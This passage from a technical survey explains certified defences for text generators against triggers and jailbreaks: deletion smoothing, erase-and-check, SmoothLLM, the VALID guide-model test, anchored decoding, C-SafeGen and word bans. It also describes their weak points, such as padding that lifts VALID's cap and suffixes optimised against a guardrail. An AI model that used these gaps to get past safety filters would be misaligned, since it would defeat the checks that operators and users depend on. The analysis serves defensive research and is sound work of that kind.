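The empty copies impose a further limit. Suppose the decoder would choose a different token if it had no input. Every empty copy then votes against the token we want to certify. For an input of n tokens, this means

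p_A ≤ 1 − qⁿ.

The decoder chooses some output tokens only when it receives at least one input token. For these output tokens, the insertion bound allows at most two insertions in a ten-token input and at most four in a 15-token input, whatever the deletion rate. At a deletion rate of q = 0.9, the decoder can choose such a token for 95% of the randomly shortened inputs only if the full input has at least 29 tokens. The certificate for six insertions requires that share, so in a shorter review it can cover only tokens that the decoder would choose without any of the review.

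Yelp reviews show how quickly accuracy falls even when the task is only to predict a rating from one to five stars. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with the length n of the text:

rate = max(q_min, 1 − k/n).

Long texts keep about k words regardless of length, while short texts lose a fraction q_min of their words. Adding a word changes the text's length n and therefore the deletion rate, so the simple bound no longer applies and the certificate takes more calculation. The reviews averaged 134 words. A wrong prediction counts as a radius of zero.

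| Minimum deletion rate | Words kept in long reviews (k) | Correct ratings | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | All | 69.3% | None |
| 50% | 65 | 67.9% | 0.16 words |
| 70% | 39 | 65.3% | 0.41 words |
| 90% | 13 | 57.0% | 0.99 words |
| 95% | 6 | 48.4% | 1.41 words |

At a 90% minimum rate, the model loses 12 points of accuracy and the average radius is just under one word. Quality would drop more when rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, since the output must also preserve the subject and details. Varying the rate mainly helps with long texts, and a ten-word review still loses at least the minimum share of its words.

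### A limit on any stability certificate

Part of this conflict would remain with any other method. Suppose that faithful rewrites of the reviews "food is always amazing" and "staff is always amazing" each begin with the same word as the original. Adding one word to either review can produce "food staff is always amazing". If both rewrites were certified against one added word, the rewrite of this third sentence would have to begin with both "food" and "staff", which is impossible, so no proof technique can certify both.

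In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers. "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certified radius of one replaced word around the first sentence forces the same label on the other two, which may be wrong for one of them.

Validity is a weaker requirement than an unchanged output. Suppose that, for a clean review at q = 0.9, "a" gets 40% of the votes for the next token, "the" gets 35%, other harmless tokens share the rest, and expletives get none. One added token could raise "the" to 41.5% and lower "a" to 36%, so we can't certify that the output stays the same. But after three added tokens, "a" still has at least 29% and all expletives together have at most 27%, so no expletive can win this step.

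This certificate covers only one step, and a proof for the whole sentence would have to cover every context the attacker could create. The decoder would also still have only one or two words of the review as input.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, also erase tokens, but systematically and to screen the input. They defend against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request so that a language model will answer it. A safety filter checks the prompt and every version of it with up to d tokens erased. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

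If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the erased versions is the original request. Whenever the filter would flag that request by itself, the system is certain to reject the altered prompt. For any added sequence α of at most d tokens, then,

average rejection rate for P + α ≥ average rate at which the filter flags P,

where both averages are over harmful prompts P. The certified rate is simply the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts without an attack. It was 92% when the filter was Llama 2 with suitable instructions. A much smaller classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 test prompts after fine-tuning.

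Kumar and colleagues' method flags an input if at least one version of it, with up to d tokens erased from the end, is flagged. They prove that a majority vote over these versions would give a weaker guarantee, certifying suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The number of versions of a prompt that the filter has to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives this number, including the prompt itself, for a 20-token prompt in which the attacker may have added up to six of the tokens.

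| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Scattered | 60,460 |

With DistilBERT as the filter, checking a prompt for one added block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds on average. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. The safe prompts in this test averaged about 14 tokens, and a longer document would take far longer. Checking more versions of a prompt also raises the chance of a false alarm. DistilBERT still accepted at least 98% of safe prompts in these tests, but Llama 2's accuracy fell noticeably as the number of versions grew.

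Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover the trigger inputs in the Yelp experiment. Without the trigger, "food is always amazing no matter what i order ." is harmless and a good filter accepts it, so erasing the trigger doesn't lead the system to reject the input. It protects the filter's verdict on requests that are already harmful, and its proof doesn't cover the text that the generator writes.

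The certificate also covers only harmful prompts, so an attacker may still be able to get a safe prompt rejected. Kumar and colleagues consider such an attack pointless, since users have no reason to sabotage their own requests. It could matter for a summariser, though, because somebody who doesn't want a document summarised could add a few words that set off the filter.

### Smoothing large language models

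Chen and colleagues compute tighter certificates for detectors of harmful prompts in their work on worst-case robustness. They add noise to a prompt by randomly replacing tokens with other tokens or with a mask. Let g(x) be the share of noisy copies of x that the detector flags. The goal is to find the lowest possible value of g(x′) for an altered prompt x′.

Chen and colleagues treat finding the worst detector as a knapsack problem. Each possible noisy text z has a weight, its probability when the noise starts from x, and a value, its probability when the noise starts from x′. The worst detector flags texts whose weights add up to the observed g(x) and whose total value is as low as possible. We find it by choosing the texts with the lowest ratio of value to weight first. With Gaussian noise, this gives Cohen and colleagues' certificate. If the detector gives only yes-or-no verdicts, it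 can't flag a text fractionally, which can tighten the bound further.

On a standard set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B had an average radius of 6.41 when the attacker could change only a padded region reserved for a suffix. Padding gives the prompt a fixed length, so adding a suffix amounts to replacing blanks. Without padding, the certificate would not cover an added word. The certificate in *CluCERT* does not cover added words either.

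Much larger radii may not be desirable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous". The added words arguably make the request harmless, so a detector should be able to change its classification.

SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse), returns generated text. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and generates a response to every copy. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority verdict. The property it aims to protect is validity.

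The original certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this and found that it doesn't hold. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate never dropped to zero. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the rate after k changes was about

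0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. If the defence changes M characters in each copy, a copy gets a safe response with probability at least

α = (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k of the M changes fall in the suffix].

The probability that at least half of the N copies get safe responses is then at least

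Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24. With ε = 0.05, the fitted curve gives k = 6. They recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of a successful defence, but by their formula α is about 0.93 and three copies already give 98.6%.

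This is more a forecast from known attacks than a proof against all attacks. The value of ε comes from measurements on two 7-billion-parameter models, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra warn that the fitted curve may not apply elsewhere. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the random changes. If an attacker found a suffix that still worked in 60% of copies with at least six changes, the lower bound on α would fall to 0.39. Adding more copies would then eventually push the certified probability towards zero.

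Short triggers are a problem even without a clever attacker. Suppose somebody adds a six-letter trigger to the review line, bringing it to 54 characters. Changing 10% of the characters, rounded down, means five changes per copy, and all five miss the trigger in 54% of the copies. Even if a single changed letter always disabled the trigger, α would be only 0.46. Changing more characters would hit the trigger more often but would also garble more of the review.

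## Bounding the output whatever the input

A certificate that covers up to six inserted words does not hold for seven, and an attacker who writes the whole input can insert any number. Some methods therefore restrict what the system releases, without limiting the input.

Emde and colleagues designed their method, *domain certification*, for chatbots that should stay on one subject, such as health. Unwanted responses are those on other subjects that somebody might try to get or that could do harm, such as advice on tax fraud. For a single unwanted text y, the certificate has the form

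M(y|x) ≤ ε for every input x,

where M(y|x) is the probability that the system responds to x with exactly y.

### A guide that never sees the input

The VALID algorithm uses two models. The main model L is large and capable, but an attacker can manipulate it through its input. The guide G is a small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. G scores each response without access to the input, so a trigger can't change the score of a given response.

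1. L generates a response y to the input x.
2. The system computes the probability of y under each model, L(y|x) and G(y).
3. If y has N tokens and log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, the system releases y.
4. Otherwise it discards y and tries again. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

The threshold k is in bits per token. At k = 5, L may assign the response up to 2⁵ = 32 times the probability that G does per token, on average.

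The cap follows in two steps. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never releases it. If y passes, then L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most that probability. With at most T attempts,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) T G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the cap holds for every input, including triggers that nobody has found yet.

For example, suppose an unwanted text has six tokens and G gives each a probability of 0.001. Then G(y) is 10⁻¹⁸. With k = 5 and T = 1, the cap is 2³⁰ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about one in a billion. If G gave each token a probability above 1/32, the cap would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

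The test blocks some obvious attacks. In an example from Emde and colleagues, asking L to repeat the sentence "The cow drinks milk" makes that response very likely under L, which can push the log-ratio over the threshold. A vaguer question, such as which animal drinks milk, makes the sentence less likely under L, so it may pass. An attacker has to make the unwanted text likely enough for L to generate it but not so likely that it fails the test, and usually can't see G's scores.

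### Certificates and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted subject | Main model | Size of guide | Unwanted test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million parameters | Film reviews, an old Bible and other prose |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | The same texts, and news on other topics |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

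When k was set so that the system refused 10% of the permitted texts, the cap was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the unwanted texts in all three tests. A *domain certificate* is stricter, because it requires the same cap on every unwanted text. For medical questions, a cap of 10⁻⁵ on every unwanted test text meant refusing 15% of the good answers. Nobody can list all unwanted texts, so these certificates cover only the ones in the test set.

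On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the unrestricted model answered 73.4% correctly. When a correct answer counted only if the system would also release it, the score fell to 66.7% with a cap of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰. Scores were lower on medical and related questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 37.1% with a cap of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a cap of 10⁻¹⁰.

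Allowing five attempts (T = 5) cut refusals of good answers by about half for most values of k, while raising the cap only fivefold. If every proposal had an independent 10% chance of failing, five attempts would cut refusals to one in 100,000. The much smaller improvement suggests that failures cluster on certain questions, whose good answers keep failing the test.

The guide can be a poor generator because VALID needs it only to score text. In a toy task of sorting numbers and letters, a small guide model trained only on the permitted task produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with over 91% for the main model.

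### One unwanted text and all of them

An attacker who wants abusive text doesn't usually care about the exact wording. If each position in the six-token example has 30 suitable words, there are 729 million abusive texts. Each has a cap of about one in a billion, and the caps add up to 78%.

The system could produce abuse that often. If a prompt made L spread 78% of its probability evenly over all these texts, each would have a probability of about one in a billion, just low enough to pass the test.

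Emde and colleagues recognise that adding up the caps is impractical and use the largest cap instead. But they also suggest that a service with ten requests a second could limit itself to one response a year from its test set of unwanted texts by certifying a cap of about 10⁻⁹. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this cap is low enough for one particular text, but if the set contained 10,000 texts, the caps would allow about 3,000 unwanted responses a year.

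A fixed budget for the whole response solves this. VALID adapts its test from Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given copyrighted work. If no text is more than 2ᴷ times as likely under the first model as under the safe one, the same factor applies to any set E of texts:

probability of E ≤ 2ᴷ × probability of E under the safe model.

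Suppose VALID used a budget of K = 10 bits per response, with T = 1, and G assigned abusive texts a total probability of one in a million. The probability of an abusive response would then be at most about 0.1%, whatever the input.

The drawback is that good responses use up the budget too. Emde and colleagues describe a response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G. Each token uses one bit of the budget, so a budget of ten bits would block the response after ten tokens. They therefore let the budget grow with the length of the response.

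Greedy decoding also avoids the problem of adding up caps. L then gives its chosen response a probability of 1, so the system releases it only if G(y) is at least 2^(−kN). At k = 5, no text with an average token probability below 1/32 under G can appear, however many such texts there are. But acceptable responses have to meet the same standard, a perplexity of at most 32 under G. In the Yelp experiment, outputs had an average perplexity of about 22 without the defence and 35 with it. With a guide that scored text like the language model used there, the system would release a typical output of the undefended model and reject a typical output of the defended one.

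### Rewriting reviews and answering messages

VALID suits responses that are typical of a subject, but a good rewrite of a review depends on the review itself, which the guide G doesn't receive as input. If the review praises the calamari, L may assign the word "calamari" a probability close to 1 where the rewrite should mention it, while G assigns it a low probability.

In a hypothetical example with three possible outputs of ten tokens each, L assigns ordinary words four times the probability that G does, a log-probability difference of two bits per word. Words taken from the source have a probability of 0.9 under L and 0.0001 under G. After a successful trigger, an expletive has a probability of 0.9 under L and one in a million under G.

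| Output | Bits per token | Result at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ordinary words | 2.0 | Released |
| Seven ordinary words and three from the source | 5.3 | Refused |
| Nine ordinary words and one expletive | 3.8 | Released |

With these numbers, the system refuses a faithful rewrite and releases an abusive one. The threshold applies to the average over all tokens, so a single expletive among ordinary words can go undetected. In Emde and colleagues' tests, the unwanted texts were on entirely different subjects, which tends to make many of their words unlikely under G. An abusive restaurant review is still about a restaurant, so fewer of its words may be unlikely. Emde and colleagues warn that a guide may be unable to distinguish sentences with similar words and opposite meanings.

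Padding exploits the same weakness. If the six-token text from the first example is followed by ten predictable words, each with a probability of 0.3 under G, its cap rises from one in a billion to more than 1.

Generic dialogue replies do better. "I have no idea" suits so many messages that L and G should give it similar probabilities, so it would pass easily. A useful reply often repeats details from the message, such as the name of the user's graphics card, and incurs the same penalty as a faithful rewrite. The system keeps trying until it gets a reply that is likely enough under G, which could make a chatbot blander.

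The cap is also weaker for short replies. Suppose G has learned from polite conversations and gives "shut" a probability of 0.0001 as a first word, then 0.5 to "up" and 0.3 to the end marker. At k = 5, the cap on the reply "shut up" is 49%. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues focused on responses of at least ten tokens because shorter ones can be ambiguous. For example, "10 million people every year" could be about geography or a disease.

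The guide also can't measure whether a reply fits the message. For example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer to a question about how often to file tax returns but a bad answer to one about how often to shower.

Letting the guide see the input would make faithful rewrites easier to release. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) does this to reduce copying of copyrighted text. At every step, it mixes the next-token probabilities of a capable model with those of a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. A budget limits how far the mixture can move from the safe model over the whole response. This closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter capable model, the generation overhead was only about 10%.

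For review rewriting, the safe model could be a second encoder-decoder trained on clean pairs. It would assign "calamari" a high probability when the review mentions calamari. But a trigger could then affect the safe model too, and the guarantee is only relative to that model's behavior on the same input. Vyas and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the prompt contains a copyrighted text and an instruction to print it. The safe model prints it too, so the guarantee holds but doesn't prevent the copying. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that models can meet Vyas and colleagues' criterion and still enable verbatim copying. The equivalent for abusive output is a user who types an insult and asks the chatbot to repeat it, as Tay's users did.

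He and colleagues mainly set the budget on the average log-ratio (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), which limits rare events much less than a budget on the largest log-ratio. They also give a version of their guarantee for the largest log-ratio. Suppose the safe model produces abuse once in a million responses. With an average budget of two bits, the mixture could still produce abuse about 13% of the time. Limiting the largest log-ratio to two bits would cap the rate at four in a million.

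### C-SafeGen

A separate classifier, called a guardrail, can also check the text during generation. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines this with a statistical bound on the remaining risk.

1. The model generates text until it reaches the likely end of a claim, such as a full stop or a line break.
2. The guardrail reads the input and the text so far, and scores it as safe or as one of several kinds of unsafe text.
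3. If the safe score doesn't exceed the highest unsafe score by a set margin, the system deletes the latest claim and generates a new one.
4. If generation gets stuck, the system randomly alters the model's stored internal vectors to get a different continuation.

Checking each claim saves time because the system doesn't have to discard a whole response for one bad sentence. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, without step 4, this method gives the same distribution as generating complete responses and keeping only those the guardrail accepts. That isn't true in general. Suppose a response can begin with either of two acceptable claims, each with probability 0.5. After the first, 10% of continuations are safe, and after the second, 90% are. If complete responses were filtered, 10% of those kept would begin with the first claim. Backtracking retries only the continuation, so the first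 claim still appears half the time. The error doesn't affect the risk bound, which Kang and colleagues derive separately.

The bound comes from running the whole system on a set of calibration prompts. The risk of each response is one minus the guardrail's probability that it is safe. The bound is the average of these risks plus a margin for sampling error. If the average were 5% on 200 prompts, for example, the bound would be about 9% with 95% confidence. If every risk were zero on 100 prompts, the bound would still be about 3%.

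The proof limits only the average risk across responses, although the theorem reads as if it limited the risk of each one. An average risk of 10% could mean that one response in ten is completely unsafe.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, using Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. They made the requests harder to refuse by adding suffixes from a gradient-based attack. Claim-by-claim checking had the lowest measured risk and the lowest bound of the six methods they compared. When they set a target of 10% average risk, every configuration they evaluated stayed below it. A response took about 7 seconds, or under 5 when the system stored the guardrail's intermediate calculations. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds and had a higher risk.

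The bound holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and an attacker can choose prompts that don't. Suppose a trigger that always works appears in 1% of calibration prompts and all other prompts are harmless. The average risk is 1%, but an attacker who sends only that trigger succeeds every time. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) make the general point that if attackers make up a share α of uses and succeed with probability σ, the harm they cause depends on ασ, however low the average error is on ordinary prompts.

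Including attacks in the calibration set helps only against similar attacks. Kang and colleagues optimised their suffixes against the language model, so their bound doesn't cover an attacker who also optimises against the guardrail and the backtracking. They acknowledge that new attack strategies after deployment could make the system less safe than the bound suggests.

A bound for one fixed prompt doesn't need an assumption about future prompts. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and add up their probabilities to get a proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. In one test, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three acids. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of compute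 found no harmful responses and could show only that the rate was below about 5%. The search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million. This method can show that a given trigger works, but not that no trigger exists.

C-SafeGen also depends on the guardrail's accuracy, because it uses the same guardrail to choose which claims to delete and to score the risk of the result. Abuse that the guardrail misclassifies as safe therefore lowers the measured risk. High test scores are only limited evidence against such errors. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three guardrail classifiers for toxicity and drew a box around each one's internal vectors for known harmful prompts. The classifiers had good test results, but in every configuration with such boxes, a formal check found points inside them that the classifier would accept as safe. These points are vectors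 and may not correspond to any prompt that somebody could type.

### Banning words during decoding

For the simplest guarantee, the system sets the probability of any token that would complete a banned word to zero at each generation step. The banned words then can't appear in the output, whatever the input. This guarantee needs neither a guide nor calibration prompts, and it holds under greedy decoding and under sampling at any temperature. In the terms used earlier, it is a validity certificate with an unlimited radius.

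The check has to apply to the text, not just to single tokens. If "feud" is banned and the tokeniser splits it into "fe" and "ud", the generator can still produce the word even if the vocabulary has no token for it. Banning both pieces would block many harmless words, so the system should block "ud" only when it would complete the banned word. Amer and colleagues note that a simple program can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, reading each character once. It can also handle some context, such as allowing a word only when a particular second word follows it.

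If Zhang and colleagues had banned every phrase on the public list they used to judge outputs, no attack could have produced a listed phrase. With their full defence, 15 to 22 sentences in 100 were still profane. A ban also avoids the gaps that their word-removal filter left in sentences, because the decoder can generate another word instead and continue.

The word generated instead may be just as bad, because the guarantee covers only the output's spelling, not its meaning. If a trigger has made an expletive the most probable token, the second most probable could be a misspelling of it or an insult that isn't on the list.

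A word ban and VALID can complement each other. The ban stops a listed expletive in an otherwise ordinary sentence, even when VALID may release that sentence. VALID can make long off-topic responses unlikely even if they contain no banned word. Neither reliably stops an on-topic insult made of ordinary words.

Amer and colleagues prove that no program can exactly enforce certain rules about meaning. If a model can produce every possible text, for example, no filter can block all false statements of arithmetic and allow all true ones. A generator with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter exists in principle and the proof doesn't apply. For abuse, the practical difficulty is deciding what belongs on a list of abusive outputs. The same reply can be helpful or cruel depending on the message it answers, so a complete list would have to consist of pairs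 of inputs and outputs.
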